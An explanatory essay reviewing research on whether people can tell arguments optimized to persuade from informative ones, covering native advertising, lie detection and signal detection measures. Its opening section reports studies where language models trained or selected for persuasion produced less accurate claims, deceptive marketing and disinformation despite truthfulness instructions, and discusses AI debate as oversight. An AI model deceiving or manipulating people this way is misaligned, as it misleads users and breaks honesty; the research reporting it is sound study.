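# Can people detect when an argument was optimized to convince them rather than inform them?

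## What is the difference between convincing and informing?

An argument can help people understand a question or move them towards an answer that someone has already picked for them. Many arguments do some of both. Researchers in psychology, marketing and philosophy have long studied how well audiences tell the two purposes apart, and computer scientists have joined them now that AI systems hold conversations with the public. The findings matter for advertising, politics and health advice. They also matter for debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers, each trying to win, and a human judge has to pick the correct one.

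Two short texts about a nuclear power station illustrate the differences an audience could notice between convincing and informing. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,034 British adults read one text or the other. The persuasive text, 322 words drawn from government policy documents, presented only benefits: nuclear power is a reliable low-carbon source of energy, it would help the country meet its 2050 climate target, construction could create 10,000 jobs, and the industry had committed to cutting construction costs by 30%. The balanced text, at 313 words, kept these benefits and added the drawbacks: a high cost per unit of energy compared with renewables, and the difficulties of safe operation and long-term waste storage. It also gave energy costs as ranges and noted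 that the jobs figure was a low-quality estimate from earlier projects.

The persuasive text could be written without lying. The benefits it lists also appear in the balanced text, and the two score almost the same on readability. A reader who has both can immediately see that the persuasive text leaves out the drawbacks and margins of error. But readers seldom have both, and someone with only the persuasive text sees several good reasons and no objections. An honest text looks the same when there are no serious objections to report.

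*Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella. Their advantages clearly outweigh their disadvantages, so a leaflet that informs parents may differ little from one that persuades them. For breast cancer screening, the balance is unclear for some women, and the two kinds of leaflet differ a good deal. How much readers can infer about a writer's aim from a one-sided text therefore depends on how one-sided the facts are, which is usually what they are trying to find out. Caveats are no more reliable as a sign of the writer's aim, because people tend to trust two-sided messages more, other things being equal, and a persuader who knows this can include a few harmless admissions.

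### Selection, with or without intent

Wording alone cannot show whether an argument was optimized to convince, so it makes more sense to define optimized arguments by their origin. An optimized argument is one that a person or a training process has selected for its effect on the audience's beliefs rather than for the accuracy of the picture it gives. For example, a writer might have twenty true facts about nuclear power and room for four. A writer who wants to inform picks the four that leave a reader closest to the full picture, while one who wants to convince picks the four that push a reader furthest towards supporting it. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, accepts that informative communicators also have to select, and asks only that they select what the audience would find relevant, given its own values.

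People usually optimize an argument because they have persuasive intent, the aim of moving an audience towards a conclusion fixed in advance. But the definition of optimization does not require this intent, which matters for AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn of a political conversation. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, scored the candidates, and the participant received the highest-scoring one. With open-source models, this step added 2.32 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. The researchers wanted the model to persuade and instructed it to do so, but the selection step only ranks replies by predicted opinion change. This ranking can be done without any intent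 to persuade, and it does not take accuracy into account. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In other cases, models produce arguments optimized to persuade even though people asked them to be truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so the figures don't measure how real buyers or voters would respond.

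Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. In their terms, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if an observer can make sense of its behaviour as planning for that influence. A video recommender rewarded for engagement could come to steer viewers into a long series that they keep watching mainly because they have already started it. This could happen without the designers or the system planning it, so a viewer who looks for intent behind the recommendation may be looking for something that isn't there.

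### Persuasion, manipulation and lying

Writers define persuasion, manipulation and deception differently, though their definitions share a fairly standard core. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the kind that relies on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception as a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

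Lying is narrower still, because a liar has to assert something they believe is false, whereas people can also deceive with true statements. Brown gives the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The benefit looks far larger than the harm, but the 25% is relative to the patient's existing risk, while the 0.1% is absolute. Among people whose risk of a heart attack is 4 in 1,000, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury for every 1,000 patients. Both original figures are correct, but a patient who compares them directly will badly misjudge the trade-off. Brown calls this kind of persuasion "sneaky" because it looks like neutral information.

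Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main proposals into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure. One influential version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. Carroll and colleagues likewise use covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. The objection is that much manipulation is open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do most people who use guilt or peer pressure.

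Defining manipulation as hidden creates another problem for studying detection. If an influence counts as manipulation only when its target could not easily notice it, the definition largely answers the question of whether people notice manipulation. The term "optimized argument" leaves that question open and doesn't imply wrongdoing. A search for the most convincing argument may well find the strongest evidence, and a person who believes that argument is both convinced and informed. Kerr and colleagues point out that a message could contain all the drawbacks and uncertainties of their balanced text and still end with an explicit recommendation. Brown also allows recommendations as part of providing information.

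Brown also thinks that persuasion and manipulation can overlap. A doctor who spends most of a consultation on the virtues of a device and little on its downsides gives the patient real reasons, but also uses selective evidence, meaning true evidence chosen because it favours one side. The patient may leave with a mistaken view of the whole. Brown would call this persuasion that may also be manipulative, with the balance depending on how much the reasons influence the patient and how much the mistaken view does. That seems right, and it means that people in a study who have to sort arguments into "persuasive" and "manipulative" must divide a continuum at a point on which philosophers disagree.

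### Four abilities

"Detecting" an optimized argument can mean several things. For someone who has just read the persuasive text about the power station, it could be any of these:

- noticing the intent: somebody wants support for this plant;
- noticing the distortion: the text leaves out the cost per unit of energy and the waste;
- noticing the effect on oneself: "I am keener on the plant than I was ten minutes ago, and the text is the reason";
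- correcting for it: bringing one's opinion back to where a fair account would have left it.

Persuasive intent and distortion can each occur without the other. A customer knows that a car dealer wants a sale, but the dealer's description of the car may still be accurate. Oxman and colleagues note that writers sometimes put spin on information without meaning to.

In the power station experiment, readers of the persuasive text rated it as more one-sided than readers of the balanced text rated theirs, and they trusted it slightly less, at 4.70 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale. Yet they expressed more support for building the plant than readers of the balanced text did. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so they cannot tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it. These are also group averages, and the people who noticed the slant may not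 have been the ones whose opinions changed. Still, the experiment shows that an audience can notice a slant and end up, on average, with a different opinion than a balanced text would have produced. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products, participants largely stood by their choices even after the researchers revealed the persuasion.

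Correction is the hardest of the four because the reader must estimate how slanted the text is. A reader who knows only that it is slanted may correct too little or too much. Without the missing facts, readers probably can't get the amount right except by luck.

Manipulative technique is also an unreliable measure of influence. In experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs and behaviour. Someone who has learned to spot the cues may therefore still miss arguments that work.

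### Measuring detection

Researchers cannot measure how well people notice persuasive intent by showing them only optimized arguments and counting how many they flag. Psychologists explained why decades ago in signal detection theory, a framework for judgments that rest on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among the theory's uses.

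The theory assumes that every text gives a reader some impression of slant. Optimized texts give a stronger impression on average, but some of them feel fair, and some informative texts feel slanted. The reader sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags any text whose impression of slant exceeds it. Flagging an optimized text is called a hit, and flagging an informative one is called a false alarm.

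A reader can raise the number of hits simply by lowering the threshold, but the false alarms then go up too. Only a reader whose impressions of the two groups overlap less can score more hits without paying for them in false alarms. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two groups lie in that reader's impressions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

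The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the groups apart. Response bias, which is separate from d′, is the reader's general readiness to call any argument manipulative. One common measure of it, c, is the distance of the reader's threshold from the midpoint between the two groups. A negative c means the reader tends to call texts manipulative.

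Take two readers, Ana and Ben, who each judge the same mixture of optimized and informative texts.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 63% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.253 | 0.332 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| c | 0 | −0.59 |

The two readers are equally good at telling the optimized texts from the others, and Ben catches many more of the optimized ones only because he is more suspicious. Neither reader is very good. Given one text of each kind and asked to pick the optimized one, a reader with a d′ of 0.51 would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

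Ben's suspicion also leads to false alarms, and how many depends on what Ben reads. Suppose 10 of 100 texts are optimized to convince. Ana flags 6 of those and 36 of the 90 informative texts, while Ben flags 8 and about 57. Ben catches two more optimized texts than Ana but wrongly dismisses about 21 more informative ones.

Without the informative texts, the experiment would show only Ben's hit rate of 80%, which a newspaper could report as people spotting four manipulative arguments in five. But a reader who flags 80% of all texts has the same hit rate and a d′ of zero. An excellent reader with that hit rate who flags only 20% of the informative texts has a d′ of 1.68. The hit rate alone can't distinguish these readers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with a memory test on which someone says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. If the tester shows only faces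 from the original list, that person gets full marks without remembering any of them. The encyclopedia adds that researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often.

The mistake has shaped a line of research. In *Bad News*, an online game that more than a million people have played, players practise spreading misinformation so that they can recognise the tricks later. In early evaluations, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as a sign that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them reanalysed the available data with a method that separates discriminability from bias. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false ones. The wording of a question can bias people in the same way. Carroll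 and colleagues warn that merely asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may make them more likely to say yes.

Adding comparison texts solves the problem only if the texts are comparable. One of the two exceptions in the reanalysis was the game's first evaluation. Its true headlines came from widely reported news and the researchers had made up the false ones, so participants could do well by recognising the news. The power station texts, which match in topic, length and readability, are much better suited to testing detection.

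Stanislaw and Todorov caution that d′ is free of response bias only if the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The assumption of equal width in particular is often doubtful. When it fails, researchers can collect graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and compare hits with false alarms at every possible threshold.

Even a valid d′ depends on the texts as well as the reader, so the same person may score well on crude advertisements and near zero on careful ones. Some pairs of texts also have no difference to detect. If the most convincing leaflet about the measles vaccine is word for word the most informative one, no reader can tell which process selected it, and a d′ of zero doesn't show a lack of skill.

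## Do people recognise advertising?

Persuasive intent should be easiest to notice in advertising, because advertisers make little secret of wanting a sale and most adults have decades of experience with adverts. Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn from this experience about why and how others try to persuade them, and how to respond. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the standard account of how people use this knowledge. Friestad and Wright criticised earlier theories of persuasion for ignoring what audiences know about a persuader's goals and tactics.

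Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket looks wonderful on him. According to the model, a cue first has to suggest a motive. The customer might remember that assistants earn commission, and infer that this one wants a sale. That inference changes what the compliment means to him, from an opinion about the jacket to a sales tactic. Friestad and Wright call this the change-of-meaning principle. He then chooses a response that suits his own goals, such as discounting the compliment, asking a friend, or buying the jacket anyway because he came in for one. He also draws on what he knows about the assistant and about jackets. The less he knows about jackets, the more he has to rely on his persuasion knowledge.

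People who know that salespeople earn commissions can still fail to recognise a sales motive. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people infer a salesperson's ulterior motives. They compared the targets of a sales attempt, who were mentally busy, with observers who had attention to spare. Both groups used the motive to judge the salesperson when it came readily to mind. When it was less obvious, the targets were less likely to use it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. Inferring a hidden motive takes mental effort, so a bystander may notice a subtle sales attempt that a customer busy with the conversation misses.

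The observers were more suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate. Main, Dahl and Darke looked for unwarranted suspicion in experiments with 102 students who were buying sunglasses at a campus kiosk. According to the University of British Columbia, sales clerks flattered customers before the purchase in one experiment and after it in another. A clerk has much less to gain from a compliment after the sale, so suspicion then is closer to a false alarm. The researchers report evidence of a "sinister attribution error", in which people suspect bad motives without good reason. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, from Main's related thesis work, found that people flattered before a purchase adjusted accurately for the ulterior motive.

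Flattery may still influence people who correctly infer the motive behind it. *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises research in which people saw an obvious ulterior motive and discounted the compliment. Their initial favourable reaction persisted alongside the more sceptical judgment.

### Adverts that look like articles

Native adverts imitate the content around them. On a news site they look like articles, and often only a label marks them as paid for. Fortune (2014) cited a survey of 542 people by Contently, a content-marketing company, in which readers were confused about what "sponsored" means. Publishers have defended the practice by saying that readers understand it, and Fortune contrasted the survey with the remark "They get the drill" from Lewis Dvorkin, who ran the sponsored-content programme at *Forbes*.

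*Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) tested labels on native adverts in two experiments. In the first, according to Brandknew's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*, participants read a page with one editorial story and one of 12 versions of a native advert, each labelled differently. More readers recognised the advert when its label contained the word "advertising" or "sponsored", and when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page. Visual attention accounted for the effect of position. Publishers mostly put labels at the top, where, according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, people are less likely to notice them.

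The most detailed results come from Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*. They showed 800 American adults a 515-word article about mobile banking, a real native advert sponsored by Bank of America. It appeared on a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. The page carried a disclosure label for 738 of the participants, and the researchers varied the label's wording, its visual prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it.

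Only 9% of these 738 people recognised the article as advertising. The share was 3.4% with the label "partner content", 9.8% with wording such as "sponsored content", and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" and the bank's name. Large type on a red background doubled recognition, from 5.5% with small grey type to 11.0%. The logo seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the clearest labels, nearly nine in ten readers did not recognise the article as advertising, or at least did not say so.

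The recognition figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked. After reading, participants listed their thoughts, did an unrelated task and answered other questions. The researchers then asked whether there had been any advertising on the page. The 48% of the full sample who said yes had to explain where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising. Coders counted someone as recognising the advert only if the answer referred to the article or to the page as a whole.

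Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some participants may have taken "advertising" to mean banners, and so failed to report an article they knew to be sponsored. Others may have noticed the label and forgotten it. Asked to pick the publisher from a list of five, only 27% of those who saw the Vox page and 40% of those who saw one of the newspapers got it right. In an experiment by Kim and Hancock, which Amazeen and Wojdynski cite, online adverts in the form of articles brought persuasion to readers' minds, but not advertising. This suggests that some readers who noticed something would still be counted as having missed the advert.

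The experiment also allows a rough estimate of discriminability. The other 62 or so participants saw the same article with a reporter's byline and an ordinary display advert. Two of them said the whole article was advertising, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. With the 9% hit rate, this gives a d′ of about 0.5, roughly the same as for Ana and Ben in the earlier example. But these readers had a much higher threshold, with a c of about 1.6, and hardly ever called the article an advert, whichever version they saw. Two false alarms are too few for a firm estimate, and the true d′ could be anywhere from zero to about 1.3. Still, the low recognition rate is plainly due in large part to people's reluctance to call something an advert if it looks like news, and they might do better if they were looking for one.

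Those two "false alarms" were also right in a sense, since the text was an advert in every version. Only the label, byline and pictures changed, so readers couldn't tell the versions apart by their wording. The experiment therefore measures whether people notice a label and connect it with the article, which is a different skill from recognising a slanted argument. Readers may miss the label and still find the article oddly enthusiastic about mobile banking. Seeing the label tells them who paid, but not which claims to doubt or what the article left out.

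### What a label changes

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on labels and similar notices in television, films, blogs, social media and news sites. All of the studies compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure. The average effects, expressed as correlations, were as follows.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure |
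|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism and critical thinking | 0.11 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.13 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not significant) |

With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.26 means that people who saw a disclosure scored, on average, about half a standard deviation higher than people who did not. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Disclosures thus raised recognition much more than they changed opinions of the brand, and they had no clear effect on intentions to buy.

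Eisend and colleagues found that recognising an advert and understanding that it is meant to persuade relate differently to people's opinion of the brand. In their statistical model, people who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better and liked it no less, while people who understood the persuasive intent liked it less, with a standardised effect of −0.33. This fits the Persuasion Knowledge Model, in which inferring a motive changes what a message means to people. But the evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests. The link between recognition and understanding rests on four estimates, and nobody randomly assigned participants to understand the intent, so the lower liking may partly reflect people who already disliked the brand being quicker to suspect it.

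Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment has the same weakness. Readers who recognised the native advert rated the publisher as less credible than other readers did (3.93 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but they also felt warmer towards journalism in general. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot fake journalism appreciate the real thing more. It seems just as likely that people who already value journalism read articles more carefully.

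The wording of disclosures matters across the wider literature too. Disclosure had a correlation of 0.42 with recognition when it used the word "advertising" and 0.20 when it did not. Its correlation with understanding of intent was 0.45 when it mentioned that intent and 0.20 otherwise, although the higher figure rests on only six estimates. People also have to see the disclosure. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that few people notice disclosures, but that those who notice them use their persuasion knowledge.

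The timing of a disclosure had a large effect on people's attitude towards the brand. Disclosures shown after the sponsored content had a correlation of −0.35 with that attitude, compared with −0.05 for the rest. But people who saw the disclosure afterwards did not understand the persuasive intent significantly better. One explanation is that people who learn of the sponsorship late revise their opinion to try to remove the advert's influence. The drop in liking does not show whether they correct by the right amount.

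The studies in the meta-analysis also cannot show whether disclosures make people more discerning overall. All of the content was sponsored, so the studies could not measure how often people mistook unsponsored articles for advertising. Labels are informative in ordinary use, since publishers don't put them on unsponsored articles, but they don't help readers detect slant in those articles.

### Are people competent with familiar advertising?

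These results might seem to understate people's abilities. Native advertising is designed to be mistaken for something else, and a person who misses it may still handle a television commercial or a sales pitch well. Friestad and Wright describe people as actively learning tactics as they meet them, so a new format should fool them at first and then lose its advantage.

There is decent evidence that people learn to recognise advertising. In the meta-analysis, disclosures increased adults' recognition of advertising, with a correlation of 0.30, but did almost nothing for children and adolescents, at 0.02. Exposure to advertising also seems to help, up to a point. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, combined 140 papers and found that persuasion knowledge rises with advertising spending up to a certain level, then begins to fall.

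*Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could make an advertiser more credible, depending on the tactic. Grayson told Kellogg Insight (2017) that people do not give the same credit to adverts they regard as manipulative, such as those with paid actors posing as satisfied customers. He suggests that people may trust an offer to match competitors' prices because they can check it more easily than a celebrity's claim to drink a particular coffee. The studies are the best evidence that consumers have a real skill, because they show people becoming more trusting as well as less, which mere suspicion would not explain.

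People seem slow to learn to recognise new advertising formats. When *Going Native* came out, Wojdynski said in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* that it would be interesting to see how recognition changed over the next couple of years, as the novelty wore off. Amazeen and Wojdynski collected their data in early 2017 and still found that only 9% of participants recognised the advert. The studies used different adverts and questions, so comparing them doesn't measure a trend, and readers may have improved since. Younger and better-educated participants recognised the advert more often, which may reflect more experience with online news. Advertisers also keep changing formats, and chatbots that promote sponsored products are now another one people have to learn to recognise.

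Even when everyone knows an advertising format, familiarity also has a limit, because people learn which kinds of tactic to trust and a seller can use a trusted tactic dishonestly. Shoppers have good reason to find a price-match promise reassuring, since a shop that charges too much will have to refund the difference. But a shop can make the same promise about a television whose model number no other shop stocks, so there is no lower price to match. The shopper recognises the advert, understands that it is meant to sell televisions, is right that price-match promises are generally trustworthy, and still overpays.

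## Can listeners tell sincere speakers from insincere ones?

Many persuaders argue for things they don't believe, and an audience that could sense this would have a useful warning. A sales assistant who tells a shopper that a price is the lowest around, for example, might reveal something through their face, voice or choice of words that a poster could not. Psychologists have tested this for decades by asking some people to lie or tell the truth and others to judge which they are doing, though lying is only one way to mislead.

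Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged messages from 4,435 speakers. The judges classified about 54% of messages correctly as truths or lies, compared with 50% by guessing. They were right about 61% of the truths but only about 48% of the lies. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each heard or watched 16 messages from strangers, usually half of them lies. Each message lasted a little under a minute, and the judges decided on the spot whether it was a lie.

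The average d′ was 0.24, less than half that of Ana and Ben. Given one lie and one truth, a judge with that d′ would pick out the lie about 57% of the time. Judges also tended to believe the messages, calling roughly 56% of them true.

These results are stable. Bond and DePaulo found group averages as high as 73% and as low as 31%, but the extremes came from small samples and look like chance. Police officers, psychiatrists and other people who meet liars at work did no better than everyone else when judging the same messages. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths, so most of the variation reflects how suspicious they were. Similarly, according to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a large replication effort found that people who trust others more believe more of what they hear but are no worse at telling lies from truths.

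Seeing the speaker does little to help people detect lies. Judges who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, while those who read transcripts did about as well as those who could both see and hear. The few signs of lying seem to be mostly in the words, so a reader may not be much worse than a listener at detecting it.

### Some speakers are simply more believable

In a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo examined how much people vary as judges and as speakers. They used 247 samples and corrected for measurement error. Judges hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Speakers differed far more in credibility, with some seeming honest and others dishonest whether or not they were lying. The outcome of a judgment depended more on the liar's credibility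 than on any other individual difference.

Communication researcher Timothy Levine attributes much of this credibility to a person's manner. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he describes an "honest demeanor" made up of 11 behaviours and impressions that has little to do with actual honesty. Confident, friendly people tend to have it, while an honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. Judges also tend to agree about who seems honest, so they make the same mistakes, and asking more judges won't necessarily cancel the errors out.

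Skilled persuaders may be harder to judge than the speakers in the experiments, who were mostly students. People who sell or campaign for a living have probably kept their jobs partly because audiences believe them. They can also rehearse, and in experiments that varied preparation, Bond and DePaulo found that prepared messages seemed slightly more truthful and were slightly harder to judge correctly. People who strongly want to be believed look a little less honest, even when they are telling the truth, but an experienced speaker may have learned to hide the strain.

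People who rarely lie may be held back by an exaggerated fear of being caught. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded 200 videos about news events, some true and some false. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51%, but viewers did little better than chance at telling them apart. People who lie regularly have more opportunity to learn how poorly others detect lies.

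Levine thinks the small advantage over guessing comes mainly from a few transparent liars, whose lies almost everyone detects. Suppose one liar in seven is transparent, and judges call 39% of all other speakers liars, whether or not they are lying. The judges would catch about 48% of lies, as they did in the meta-analysis, even though they could not tell the other six liars from honest speakers. This shows only that Levine's explanation is possible, because a slight ability to detect every liar would produce the same average. But in the 2008 analysis, people did vary in how detectable their lies were. If Levine is right, 54% probably overstates how accurately audiences judge professionals, since transparent liars are unlikely to keep such jobs for long.

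### Are listeners looking for the wrong signs?

People around the world say that liars avoid eye contact, which is false. Perhaps judges would do better if they knew what to look for. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested this idea by breaking accuracy into three parts. The first is how well a speaker's behaviour predicts whether they are lying, and the second is how well the same behaviour predicts the judges' verdicts. The third is how closely the two sets of predictions match. Expressed as correlations, the parts multiply to give the accuracy of the judgments:

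0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 means that judges mostly respond to the right behaviour, whatever they say about eye contact. Their verdicts depended only weakly on eye contact and much more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent. Teaching them to use exactly the right signs would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Accuracy is limited mainly because lying barely shows in behaviour. The figure for how clearly it shows is 0.36, while the equivalent figure in other kinds of judgment averages 0.80. If lies showed that clearly, the same judges would reach an accuracy of about 0.47.

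Hartwig and Bond inferred the 0.93 from their other figures by assuming that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. Under another plausible assumption it falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which would leave judges somewhat more room to improve. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also objects to treating signs such as hesitation and eye contact as independent when they come in clusters. But Levine agrees that behaviour is a poor guide to lying, and advises interviewers to ignore it.

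Some psychologists think people detect lies without being aware of it. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues that the brain and body register deception consistently, and that accuracy improves when researchers use measures that bypass conscious judgment. The evidence is mixed, however, and a reply, *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection*, cites two experiments that failed to replicate an earlier positive result. Even if people do detect lies unconsciously, this is of little help to them as listeners, because their conscious judgments are still close to guesses.

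### Believing by default

All these experiments ask people to judge honesty, and being asked may itself greatly help them spot lies. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally accept what others tell them without considering that it might be false. This makes conversation possible, and it usually leads to correct beliefs because most people are honest most of the time. If 90% of statements are true, someone who believes everything will be right 90% of the time. The judges in the meta-analysis, who correctly identified 61% of truths and 48% of lies, would be right only about 60% of the time.

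The drawback is that someone who believes everything never catches a lie. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, describes how people become suspicious under the theory. First, something such as a strange manner has to trigger suspicion. The listener then scrutinises the message and judges it deceptive if the evidence is strong enough, but otherwise goes back to believing. A smooth persuader may never trigger suspicion in the first place.

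*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect anything, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is near zero instead of 54%. The example is slightly unfair, since participants have little reason to care who the other person is. But *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) also notes that people in typical lie-detection studies seldom judge honesty unless someone asks them to. The readers who didn't notice that the banking article was sponsored may likewise have had nothing to make them wonder who had paid for it.

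The psychologist Street argues that people with little evidence make an informed guess from what they know about the situation, rather than believing by default. Both this theory and Levine's predict that friends will trust each other. Street would expect customers at a used-car dealership to lean towards disbelief, because they think dealers often lie. Levine could answer that the dealership triggers suspicion, so the two theories are hard to tell apart in practice. Under both, a persuader does best where people expect honesty.

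### Persuaders who are not lying

A persuader can also mislead without lying. Suppose a buyer asks about the roof of a house, and the owner replies that a builder inspected it in the spring. That is true, but the builder found rot. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. It differs from a lie of omission, in which the owner would just fail to mention the rot.

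Rogers and colleagues found in two pilot studies and six experiments that paltering is common in negotiations. More than half of the business executives in one study admitted doing it, according to Time. An earlier version of the paper reports that paltering can help negotiators get a better deal. One of the authors, Francesca Gino, lost tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* documents where the data for the paltering paper came from. The concept of paltering doesn't depend on those data, but the estimates of how common and profitable it is deserve some caution.

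Todd Rogers suggested in Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that people who palter, or mislead with true statements, may feel less deceptive than liars do. If so, they may show even less of the discomfort that listeners associate with lying. They also don't have to invent anything, and even a perfect detector of false statements would miss them. But the experiments were mainly about the use and consequences of paltering, and did not establish how well listeners can tell palterers from people who mean to inform (d′).

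Other persuaders come to believe their own arguments. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random shortly before each debate. They paid debaters for accurate answers about facts relevant to the motion, and measured their attitudes and confidence in their position. Debaters had shifted towards the side they had to defend before the debate began, and the exchange of arguments did not close the gap between the two sides' views. Because the sides were random, the debaters' earlier opinions cannot explain the difference.

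Signs of insincerity, such as ambivalence, come from a gap between what a speaker says and what they believe. Self-persuasion narrows the gap by changing the belief, so there is less to notice. A politician who believes a false claim is not lying, as *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out, and a listener who decides that the politician is sincere has judged correctly. In the debates, moreover, sincerity was no guide to the truth. Chance decided which side each debater would come to favour, so a judge who could read their minds would learn nothing about which side was right. (AI debaters may also have to argue against their own beliefs, but whether anything similar happens to them is a separate question.)

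The shift was only partial, and the debate study did not test whether it made speakers seem more sincere. An earlier experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), comes closer to testing this. People who learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test became more overconfident about their results. Raising participants' confidence with partly random feedback made them more persuasive face to face.

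Self-persuasion would also make it harder to test people's sincerity by questioning them. *Assessing lying about opinions* (2026) describes an interview method that asks people for their opinion and then asks them to argue the opposite as a devil's advocate. Someone who lied in the first answer gives their real view in the second, and the method is meant to work because people argue better for what they believe. A debater who has spent the preparation time finding good arguments for the assigned side might well pass.

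### What listeners judge well

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that if listeners were easy to fool, speakers would gain so much from deceiving them that people should eventually stop listening to one another. They conclude that people must have ways of guarding against misinformation, and describe two kinds. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they check what is said against what they already believe.

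Sperber and colleagues also question the evidence that belief comes first. Truth-default theory draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. In one of Gilbert's experiments, participants learned supposed meanings of Hopi words. They had no knowledge to check these against and no reason to care whether they were right, so their failure to resist false ones is weak evidence of how people treat claims that matter to them.

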